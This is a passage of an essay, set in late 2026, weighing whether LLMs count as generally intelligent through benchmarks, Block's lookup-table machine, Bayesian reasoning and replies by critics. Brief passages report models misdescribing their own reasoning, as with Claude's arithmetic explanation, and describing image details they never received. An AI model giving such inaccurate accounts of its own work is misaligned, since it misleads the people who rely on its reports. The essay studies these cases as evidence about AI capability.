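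Most of the drop from 97% to 86% follows from arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get all four questions in a group right 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. At 96% the figure is 85%. If the models had completely lacked some abilities, their mistakes would have been concentrated in a few groups, and the consistency score would have stayed closer to 97%. The best models' failures therefore look more like scattered mistakes than missing abilities.

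People make slips too. A person who misreads one simple question in fifty would fail about 8% of the groups, the same share as GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam is also hard on the models because its authors looked for questions that models get wrong. A test for people made the same way would contain many optical illusions. On elementary questions in words, the best models of November 2026 were probably close to the common floor or above it.

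Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text or symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. *StateSight* (2026) tested whether models can work out a spatial arrangement from a picture. Their most common error was misperceiving the picture or reconstructing it wrongly, followed by faulty reasoning.

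*StateSight* gave 30 adults the same 60 questions, which is useful because researchers often only assume that a task is easy for humans. It counts a question as easy if at least 80% of the participants answered correctly, so up to six of the 30 could fail an easy question. Some questions were hard for both people and models. Researchers who want to test the common floor need baselines like this one, preferably from a more representative group than this convenience sample.

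Models still had a visual gap in late 2026, but it is doubtful that this should count against general intelligence. Blind people have general intelligence, and a sighted person who often miscounts mugs may just have poor eyesight. Models have more trouble seeing the picture than reasoning about it, at least in *StateSight*. The weakness would matter more if models also couldn't reason about space at all, but a model that can find its way through dozens of unfamiliar games doesn't seem to have that problem.

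Lasting memory is a larger gap. It is the ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points, and neither the games nor the exam requires a model to remember anything the next day. A model's weights don't change while it plays. Software can save its notes and supply them later, and good enough notes might make up for a lot. But a person who has spent an afternoon learning a game will usually play it better the next morning without having written anything down, while an LLM without saved notes has to work out the rules again.

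## Replies on whether the same behaviour justifies the same conclusion

Some critics would deny that a model was intelligent even if developers closed the remaining gaps and it could do everything a person can do with words, pictures and memories. They object to how Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour. Chen and colleagues write, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than LLMs already provide. These critics reply that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a machine.

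### How the inference works

The commentary's reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who called reasoning from an effect to a possible cause "abduction". Gilbert Harman later popularised the version in which we compare several possible causes and accept the one that best explains the effect.

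In one of their examples, someone's laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window. A burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. A broken lock would favour the burglar. The owner considers how much each story explains, how simple it is and how well it fits what they already know, and provisionally accepts the better one. A message from the friend apologising for borrowing the laptop would overturn a conclusion that a burglar took it.

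An inference from behaviour can go wrong if we overlook another explanation for the behaviour. A student may do well in an exam through luck, cheating or memorised answers rather than understanding. Examiners can usually ignore these possibilities because they know roughly what students are like and take precautions against cheating. Most replies to the commentary propose an alternative explanation that is far more plausible for a machine than for a person.

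### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers start with every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite list because English has a finite number of words. They keep only those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

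When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge says.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine with a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Any brilliance in the player's games is the grandmasters'. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent even if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because all it does is search and print.

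Block's example refutes a definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to anything. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary exception defeats it. Block says explicitly that his machine only has to be logically possible.

Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, used a similar look-up table to object to the commentary's starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The objection succeeds if doing a cognitive task means only producing the right output. Chen and colleagues can answer that a look-up table has no cognitive abilities, however good its output, but then they have to admit that what happens inside a system matters. They can admit this without giving up functionalism, which already takes a system's internal states into account.

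Block thought that intelligence could come from processing unlike ours. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and said that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He also thought that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His argument excludes one kind of process but leaves open whether LLMs use that kind.

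The table is too large to be a plausible rival explanation of anything that actually happens. Block himself mentions an estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles roughly every 0.06 seconds. He also assumed, very generously, that a machine the size of the universe could store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom.

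Even this machine would run out of replies after about 37 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if we exclude the parts of the machine too distant for their signals to arrive in time. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. With a more realistic storage density, a machine a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

In a shorter article, Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test does not logically imply intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal whatever else intelligence requires. That seems right. We usually take footprints in the snow as evidence that someone walked there, even though someone could have made them with boots on a pole.

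Maudlin considers the size of the lookup table irrelevant because he thinks LLMs now show that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. But he assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We know that the table is stupid because we know how it works. An LLM is far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way, and the table's stupidity isn't evidence about whether that way is intelligent.

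### Using all the evidence

Maudlin's main argument doesn't depend on the table. He says we first understand intelligence from our own case, and attribute it to others only on good evidence that what goes on in them is "appropriately similar to what we do". He counts a normal human brain as good evidence because, although we don't know in detail how it works, we know other people have the same kind of brain as we do. He thinks it is not prejudice to consider how a system came about, since an inference to the best explanation should take account of all the available information.

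He compares this with buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learnt that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, a quick look would no longer be enough. The apples would look the same, but their appearance would now have another likely explanation.

Maudlin is right about the principle, and it explains why we need so little evidence about people. A stranger who makes one sensible remark about the weather has hardly demonstrated general intelligence. We assume the stranger has it because almost every adult we have met did. The commentary is correct that we demand less evidence from people than from machines, but that isn't necessarily unfair.

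In the fruit comparison, a suspicious shopper could investigate further by cutting the apple open or tasting it. Maudlin, however, told another commenter that he would never count a system with very different workings as intelligent on the basis of its output alone. That would be reasonable if the output could come from a table of stored answers. But no such table could exist, and some kinds of output are very hard to explain without a general ability to solve problems, which makes his position less reasonable.

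Being built by engineers is not in itself evidence against a system's intelligence. Maudlin would be more willing to attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But evolution matters only if it makes explanations other than intelligence less likely. The relevant fact about an LLM's origin is that it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may have included the answers.

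### An example with numbers

Probability theory shows how much difference this can make. Floridi and colleagues report that some philosophers, including Peter Lipton, regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Others, notably Igor Douven, think that a good explanation deserves some extra credit that the theorem doesn't give it. The example below doesn't depend on who is right. For two competing hypotheses, the theorem says

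$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

where

- $U$ is the hypothesis that the candidate understands the subject;
- $N$ is the hypothesis that the candidate does not;
- $E$ is the evidence, such as a high mark;
- $P(U)$ and $P(N)$ are the probabilities of the hypotheses before the evidence;
- $P(U \mid E)$ and $P(N \mid E)$ are their probabilities after it;
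- $P(E \mid U)$ and $P(E \mid N)$ are the probabilities of the evidence if each hypothesis is true.

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. A high mark is strong evidence of understanding if candidates without understanding rarely get one.

Suppose a person and a machine both get a high mark in a law exam. To avoid prejudice against the machine, we start by assuming that each has a 50% chance of understanding law, which is an invented figure. The person had not seen the questions beforehand. The machine's training data probably included old papers with model answers, and the exam resembles those papers.

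| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of understanding at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a high mark with understanding | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a high mark without understanding | 2% | 80% |
| **Chance of understanding after the high mark** | **98%** | **53%** |
| Chance of solving new problems with understanding | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of solving new problems without understanding | 3% | 3% |
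| **Chance of understanding after solving the new problems too** | **99.9%** | **96%** |

Although we started with the same opinion of both, the high mark makes us almost certain about the person and barely changes our opinion of the machine. These numbers illustrate Maudlin's point. The difference comes entirely from the third row, where our knowledge of the machine's training matters.

The examiners then write problems about the laws of an imaginary country. Old papers are little help with these, so a candidate without understanding would rarely succeed. Success is now 20 times as likely with understanding as without it, so when the machine succeeds, the probability that it understands rises to 96%. If it had failed, the probability would have fallen to about 32%.

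A sceptic who gave the machine only a 5% chance at the start would reach 54% after both results, and 96% after a second, equally new set of problems. Only someone who started at zero could never change their mind. The same calculation applies to Block's table, which would succeed on any problem. No success could count against it, but it starts with a probability of practically zero because nobody could build one.

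It is difficult to know whether a problem is new. A contributor to Leiter Reports who works on computer vision said many people suspect that test questions leak into training data, even when companies aren't cheating on purpose. The best evidence comes from problems written after training ended, such as those of the 2025 olympiad, or problems that researchers generated at random, such as Dai and colleagues' sequences.

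New problems can also show that a system only seemed to understand. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a neural network trained on taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

The example is limited because it counts any general method of solving legal problems as understanding. Success on new problems is strong evidence that the machine has such a method, but not that the method resembles ours. No exam result could satisfy Maudlin if "appropriately similar" means similar in detail, but the right exam could if it means only that the system works out its answers rather than just retrieving them. The looser reading seems better, since Block's Martians would fail the strict one.

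### Does predicting the next word explain everything?

Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (*Nature* 652, p. 534). He argues that the commentary treats both people and LLMs as black boxes and compares their outputs, when only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next fragment of text. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism alone could not fully explain a system's behaviour.

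The letter is right that we know different things about the origins of people and LLMs. But "it predicts the next fragment" describes the task that developers set the network in pretraining and the form of its output, not what the network learnt to do in order to succeed.

Knowing that a network was trained to predict text doesn't tell us how it does so. Given Turing's sum, 34957 plus 70764, one such network might predict the digits that follow because it has seen the sum before, and another because it has learnt to add. Only the second would get a new sum right. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but this doesn't tell us how anyone does algebra.

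Developers know every arithmetic operation that an LLM performs, but they can't tell from those operations what it is able to do. Bergen told Johnson that he and his colleagues in the field had built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci concedes that the complexity of LLMs makes it hard to retrace their steps. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because we need to know those steps to tell whether a system adds or remembers.

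Researchers have begun to trace some of these steps. A contributor to Leiter Reports pointed to work that Anthropic published in March 2025, which included a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The model had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The researchers found that activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it began the second line, which it ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" instead, its line ended in "green".

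The model produced its poem one fragment at a time, so it was predicting text throughout, but it also chose a rhyme in advance and wrote towards it. Dai and colleagues, working on hidden Markov models, likewise found organised internal states behind the predictions. Such results are still fragmentary, and Anthropic said that its method captured only part of what the model was computing, even for short prompts. But the results show that Vannacci's explanation leaves out a great deal, including some things that we would call planning in a person.

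Floridi and colleagues agree with Vannacci about LLMs, but one of their examples shows how "it predicts the next fragment" and "it plans a rhyme" can both be true of an LLM. Jones tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit if it lands heads. Jones's clothes look random to the neighbours but are entirely predictable to someone who sees the coin. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ because they leave out different things.

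Vannacci's condition for establishing AGI is also too strict. If neuroscientists one day fully explained human behaviour by the activity of nerve cells, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci writes that no alternative explanation of human behaviour is available "nor is it needed", but this makes whether people count as intelligent depend partly on the present state of neuroscience. A complete mechanical explanation counts against intelligence only if the mechanism is of the wrong kind, like the searching and printing in Block's machine.

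Floridi and colleagues argue that an LLM has the wrong kind of mechanism, at least for reasoning about explanations. They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often complete such a sentence in its training data. They add that a model reasoning step by step imitates how people set out their reasoning, and that it can suggest an explanation but can't check whether it is true.

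This is a plausible account of the answer about Armstrong, which appears in many texts. It works less well for a proof that nobody had written, because there was no usual completion to copy. The point about checking was stronger when models only produced text. By late 2026, coding agents and the models that played ARC-AGI-3 were testing their guesses as they went. Floridi and colleagues say that giving a model another system to check its answers only proves their point. But people also need eyes and instruments to check their explanations, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

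### Building machines to pass the test

Salvaggio objects that the AI industry has turned Turing's philosophical question into a "design brief". Engineers now build LLMs to produce the signs of thought they once looked for in machines, so finding those signs proves nothing. Salvaggio calls it circular "to use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system". In Salvaggio's view, we should say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

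Good evidence supports part of this. Developers use people's ratings in training, which rewards answers that seem good, whether or not they are. GPT-4.5 passed for human in most of its Turing tests only when researchers gave it instructions on how to act like a shy teenager.

Anthropic's research on Claude found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation sounded like an honest report, but the model had apparently learnt it from people's descriptions of arithmetic. An LLM's account of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reasons.

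Some signs are easier than others to produce without the thing they indicate. A forged banknote can look perfect and be worth nothing, but someone who tried to fake the ability to swim by crossing a lake without help would have to swim. No one can fake a correct answer to a new sum just by making it look correct, either. Kind words and a confident tone are more like the banknote, and a valid proof of an unsolved problem is more like crossing the lake.

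The charge of circularity is a good reason to be careful about which tests we use. Teachers who suspect that a school has coached its pupils for one exam can set a different one rather than conclude that exams reveal nothing. They can do this whether the school wanted its pupils to learn or only to get good marks.

Salvaggio also says that engineers designed LLMs to deceive functionalists, and describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That description is closer to the view Block refuted than to functionalism, because a functionalist could reject a clever imitation after examining how it works.

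### The same verdict for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar answers hide different kinds of judgement. They gave six LLMs the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by fixed standards.

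The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well with reliable sites, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. They were more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned politically right. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models had learnt to associate some right-wing language with misinformation.

In the most revealing test, the researchers gave the models only a site's web address. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of the models' apparent assessment of the page was probably knowledge of the site's reputation. People also judge famous newspapers by reputation, without rereading them. But a correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the model assessed the page it was given. Researchers could test whether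 it did by using invented news sites, which have no reputation.

Loru and colleagues then compared software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 non-experts. Both followed the same procedure on Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The comparison covers 27 sites, because the agents could not open the others.

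| | People | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion usually ranked first | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Who owns and funds the site | Seldom chosen, often ranked last | Usually among the top three |
| Manipulative language and professional writing | More important | Less important |
| Agreement with NewsGuard | Little or none | Recognised every unreliable site, but struggled with reliable ones |

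The people and the agents largely agreed about unreliable sites, but the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. With so many different verdicts, the study is a poor example of similar verdicts reached for different reasons. The people's criteria also weren't clearly better. Professional fact-checkers also look at who owns a site, and Loru and colleagues note that the human participants often relied on style and intuition.

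The study contrasts human reasoning with the "lexical associations" and statistical patterns it attributes to LLMs. The evidence for that attribution is indirect, because the researchers analysed the models' answers, keywords and choice of criteria without examining the computations that produced them. They acknowledge this in places, writing that the models "may rely" on such associations.

Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the study and a reply to the commentary, was much less cautious in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He wrote that LLMs match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning" and that they cannot check a claim against what they know about the world. The experiment doesn't establish either statement. In the direct comparison, people and agents both put factual accuracy first, and nobody observed how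 either assessed it.

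## Whether the criterion lowers the bar

Quattrociocchi also accused Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means, in a letter to *Nature* (volume 650, page 792) written with Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Marcus published a longer version in his newsletter, and it is also available as a preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. Chen and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that sceptics raise the standard each time a machine succeeds. Both charges could be true, since they concern different people.

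### What AGI used to mean

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems with robust, flexible competence across many environments and tasks, including new ones. They describe the original standard as robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations, and autonomous pursuit of goals. In their account, the term's meaning stayed broadly stable for years, until some people began to equate AGI with good results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and others with the ability to do a large share of paid work.

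The early texts support some of this. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure, which the letter cites as a formal definition, covers every computable environment and requires the agent to discover for itself what earns reward, so breadth and coping with the unfamiliar were central. Robustness was less central, because the score is a weighted sum and an agent can fail completely in many complicated environments without losing much. The agent pursues reward, but it doesn't need goals of its own.

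The case that autonomy was part of the original meaning is even weaker. Legg and Goertzel's informal version, from 2001 onwards, mentions only the cognitive tasks that people typically do. The clearest demand for autonomy is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus regard that kind of definition as a later distortion.

They also object to treating behaviour as decisive evidence of intelligence, although Legg and Hutter judged agents only by their behaviour. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly. This is a good argument against inferring general intelligence from one skill,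 but not against relying on behaviour, because we know how limited pigeons are largely from watching them do other things.

The charge that the criterion lowers the bar is fairest when applied to learning. Chen and colleagues require breadth and depth, but their criterion doesn't include the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, though they do offer success on new problems as evidence. A system that knew an enormous amount and could learn nothing more might meet their criterion, but it would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure and worse on Chollet's.

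### Tests that measure less than they seem to

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think the commentary relies too much on benchmarks, which test separate skills under controlled conditions. Companies have strong reasons to train their models on the test questions or close imitations of them. Judges in a Turing test can also be tricked. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its ignorance and odd English. It fooled a third of the judges at a 2014 event in London. GPT-4.5's shy teenager persona worked in much the same way. But Chen and colleagues treat the Turing test as the lowest of their three levels of evidence, so their case would be only slightly weaker without it.

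The letter cites evidence from medicine that high scores can mislead. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They then changed the questions to see what the models had relied on.

They first removed the images. GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. Most of the *JAMA* questions therefore hardly tested the use of images.

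Some questions can be answered from the text, so Gu and colleagues next chose 175 from the *New England Journal* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" A model that guesses at random would get 20% right. The researchers also shuffled the options and replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5 scored as follows:

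| Version of the 175 questions | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 38% |
| Options in a new order | 71% | 32% |
| Two wrong options replaced | 74% | 29% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 91% | 20% |

GPT-5 did almost twice as well as chance without the images it should have needed. Many of the questions are on the public web, so it may have remembered some of them. The drop to exactly 20% in the last row suggests that the original set of options had helped, either by identifying a question the model had seen or by making one answer look likelier than the others. Some of the model's success may just be good guessing. Gu and colleagues did not ask doctors to answer without the images, so we don't know how well a knowledgeable person would have done.

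The older model GPT-4o scored only 3% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, but it earned no credit on the benchmark.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. They see this as a sign that models associate familiar images with familiar answers, but acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. GPT-5 must still have used the new images often, because a model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%.

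They also read the models' explanations and found that some described features of images the models had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus stress how unstable the models became after minor changes, but the results were milder than that suggests. Shuffling the options did not lower GPT-5's score when it had the image, and without the image it got ten fewer questions right out of 175. Gu and colleagues also found modest improvement from one generation of models to the next. Their study is a strong reason to distrust a high score on a multiple-choice medical test, but it has much less bearing on an olympiad proof, where there are no options to eliminate.

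The general problem is external validity, or whether a measurement corresponds to the real-world thing it is supposed to capture. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks often lack it because test questions leak into training data and real uses differ from the test. The paper adds that researchers pursue top scores anyway because they bring reputation and money.

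New problems are the obvious remedy. In February 2026, the month the commentary appeared, mathematicians running a challenge called First Proof gave AI ten problems and a week to solve them. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. AI was therefore less consistent at research mathematics at the time than an olympiad gold might suggest, although few people with general intelligence could have solved any of the ten problems.

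### Do sceptics keep raising the bar?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* describes the pattern that Chen and colleagues complain of. Critics find simple tasks that an AI fails and say that these require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander's main example is Marcus, who in January 2020 published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later models could do such sums easily.

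Marcus could answer that the failures were only symptoms of a lack of understanding, and that fixing them doesn't give a system understanding. That is reasonable, but a critic who says so should specify in advance what would count as evidence of understanding.

Marcus has done this more than most. In Fortune (2022), he listed five tasks, such as explaining a film or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and would have accepted any three as a sign of AGI. Passing the Turing test and winning an olympiad medal were not on the list, so he did not abandon his own standard when models did both.

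Marcus did raise the bar, however. In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can do eight or more. Both agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. By their own count, four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, push the limits of the most proficient people.

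A system that could do everything on this list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete only six tasks. It would also need to complete two of the four hardest, which hardly anyone alive could do. As a minimum for AGI, this would again require the composite human. But Marcus and Brundage don't present it as a minimum. They took some of the tasks from an earlier proposal about matching leading humans, and passing a test can be good evidence of AGI even if failing it is not much evidence against it.

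The bet also complicates the letter's case against lists of tasks, since Marcus has twice proposed such a list as a test of AGI. The two positions are compatible if what matters is how open the tasks are. The bet's tasks are open in that nobody can train a model on a film that hasn't come out, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide.

A standard can change for good reasons. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people reclassify an ability as merely mechanical whenever a machine acquires it, to keep humanity special. Chess is the usual example, but as Chollet argued, there were good reasons to reclassify it.

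*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 blog post, borrows a way to tell the difference from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Ptolemy's followers kept adding small circles to their model of the heavens to fit observations they already had. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Both groups were protecting a theory, but only Newton's followers made a prediction that could have failed.

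By this standard Chollet's changes are legitimate. He began with an account of what intelligence is, and with each version of his ARC test he set out in advance what machines still had to do. When models solved the first version, the second required more complex reasoning and the third required exploration and planning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that ARC has become one more high score for companies to chase. Both views seem right, because a well-motivated test can still attract people who only want a high score. Unlike Chollet, a critic who dismisses every success as not real understanding and never names a result that would count is in the position of Ptolemy's followers.

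Chen and colleagues' charge therefore fits only some sceptics. Johnson reports the group's broader complaint that people demand more of machines than of individual humans. This is true of the hardest tasks in the bet, but not of Legg's minimal AGI or a request for lasting memory.

### Would the evidence have been enough ten years earlier?

Scientific American quotes a friend of its writer as suggesting that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. This is plausible as a guess about first impressions, but the tests people wrote down in earlier decades were often stricter. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with judges interviewing each candidate for two hours. GPT-4.5's five-minute chats would not have met those terms. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple,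 proposed that a machine should have to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee.

The evidence would probably have divided people in 2016 as it did in 2026. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, explains why. Around 2006, "AGI" marked a contrast with programs that filtered spam or detected card fraud, and any system as versatile as an LLM would have fallen on the AGI side. The term worked while every system was far from meeting anyone's definition, but the best systems have now entered what she calls a "fuzzy conceptual cloud", beyond some people's definitions and well short of others'.

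### What the reply said LLMs could not do

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also made factual claims about the LLMs of early 2026. Some aged quickly.

| Claim | How it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LLMs struggle with long tasks | Largely out of date, as METR's 27-hour time horizon shows |
| Their mathematical results mostly recombine known techniques | No longer a sign of a serious limit, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
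| They depend on people to set tasks, judge results and correct errors | Less true than it was, though people still choose most of the problems |
| They transfer poorly to new areas without special tuning | Less true. Models learnt unfamiliar games, though developers still trained them separately for many office skills |
| They are inconsistent and sensitive to wording | True to a smaller degree, as the question variants in *Humanity's First Exam* showed |
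| They lack persistent goals | Mostly true of their final aims |

In mathematics, such claims can quickly become outdated. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) listed impressive results, including OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, but judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. A mathematician guided that proof, so the August judgement may have been right about models working alone, but the proof made it much harder to defend.

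The letter's broader claim, that models do worse in real settings than in tests, held up better. Wiblin (2026) finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and treats the gap between their performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and a real shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments come closer than any exam to testing what Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mean by flexibility. But there are few of them, and their results are hard to compare with human performance because many intelligent people would run a café badly.

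### Doubts about the question

People who talk about raising or lowering the bar assume that there is only one, which the philosopher P. D. Magnus denies in *Turing cycles*. He thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake a mix of related abilities for one thing. If he is right, a standard can go down for memory while going up for mathematics, and it makes little sense to ask whether it went down overall.

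Magnus also explains why the commentary's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI" matters. He says people needed the new term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. "AGI" then came to suggest something far beyond ordinary AI, and many people use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues distinguish the two, but Magnus thinks the word still brings to mind C-3PO from *Star Wars* or Commander Data from *Star Trek*. A reader who sees "AGI has arrived" may therefore believe something the commentary never argued. This doesn't affect the argument, but it is a good reason to state the conclusion as "LLMs have general intelligence" and to specify the standard used.

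Rodriguez Louro and Rodger call the comparison between AI and human intelligence a category error. They were answering predictions that AI will surpass humans, but their reasons apply to the commentary too. They point out that groups can outperform even their most capable members, and that people built language together over thousands of years. AI systems, they say, neither cooperate nor form social bonds.

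But an ability can come from a collective and still belong to an individual, which is why a sailor stranded alone on an island remains as intelligent as before. LLMs likewise learnt nearly everything from people's writing, but this doesn't show that the resulting abilities aren't their own.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger note that about 80% of online content is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, so a model may look broad mainly because its testers share the languages and culture of its training data. This doesn't disqualify a model by the commentary's standard, since no individual speaks more than a small fraction of those languages either, but it is a reason to test breadth in languages and cultures the training data hardly covers.

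Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather drop AGI as a goal than define it better. They argue that people use the word as if they agreed on its meaning, which creates an illusion of consensus. "General" alone has at least eight senses in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system performs and how well it handles data unlike its training data. This ambiguity explains much of the dispute over the bar, because a system can improve greatly in one of these senses and hardly at all in the other. When Chen and colleagues speak of breadth, they mainly mean a variety of tasks, while Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mainly mean performance in novel situations.

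Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that definitions of intelligence contain hidden judgements about which abilities are valuable. The commentary's list of domains is open to that criticism because it includes mathematics and science but not caring for a baby. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of a single vague one, and to let more communities and disciplines help choose them.

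They concede that a better definition might solve the problem. They also accept that privacy and fairness are no less worth pursuing because people disagree about what they mean. Disagreement about the meaning of AGI is therefore not enough to make it a bad goal. Their case depends more on the claim that the term has become so loaded with hopes and fears that even careful researchers who use it will feed the hype. The reception of the commentary gives that claim some support.

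But whether AGI is a good goal and whether it exists are different questions. If a hospital's managers decided that "health" was too vague a target and counted infections instead, its doctors could still tell that a patient was healthy. Chen and colleagues could accept all three recommendations without changing their conclusion. Their conclusion, if correct, is another reason to stop treating AGI as the field's goal, because researchers would already have achieved it.

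## What would follow if the criterion were accepted

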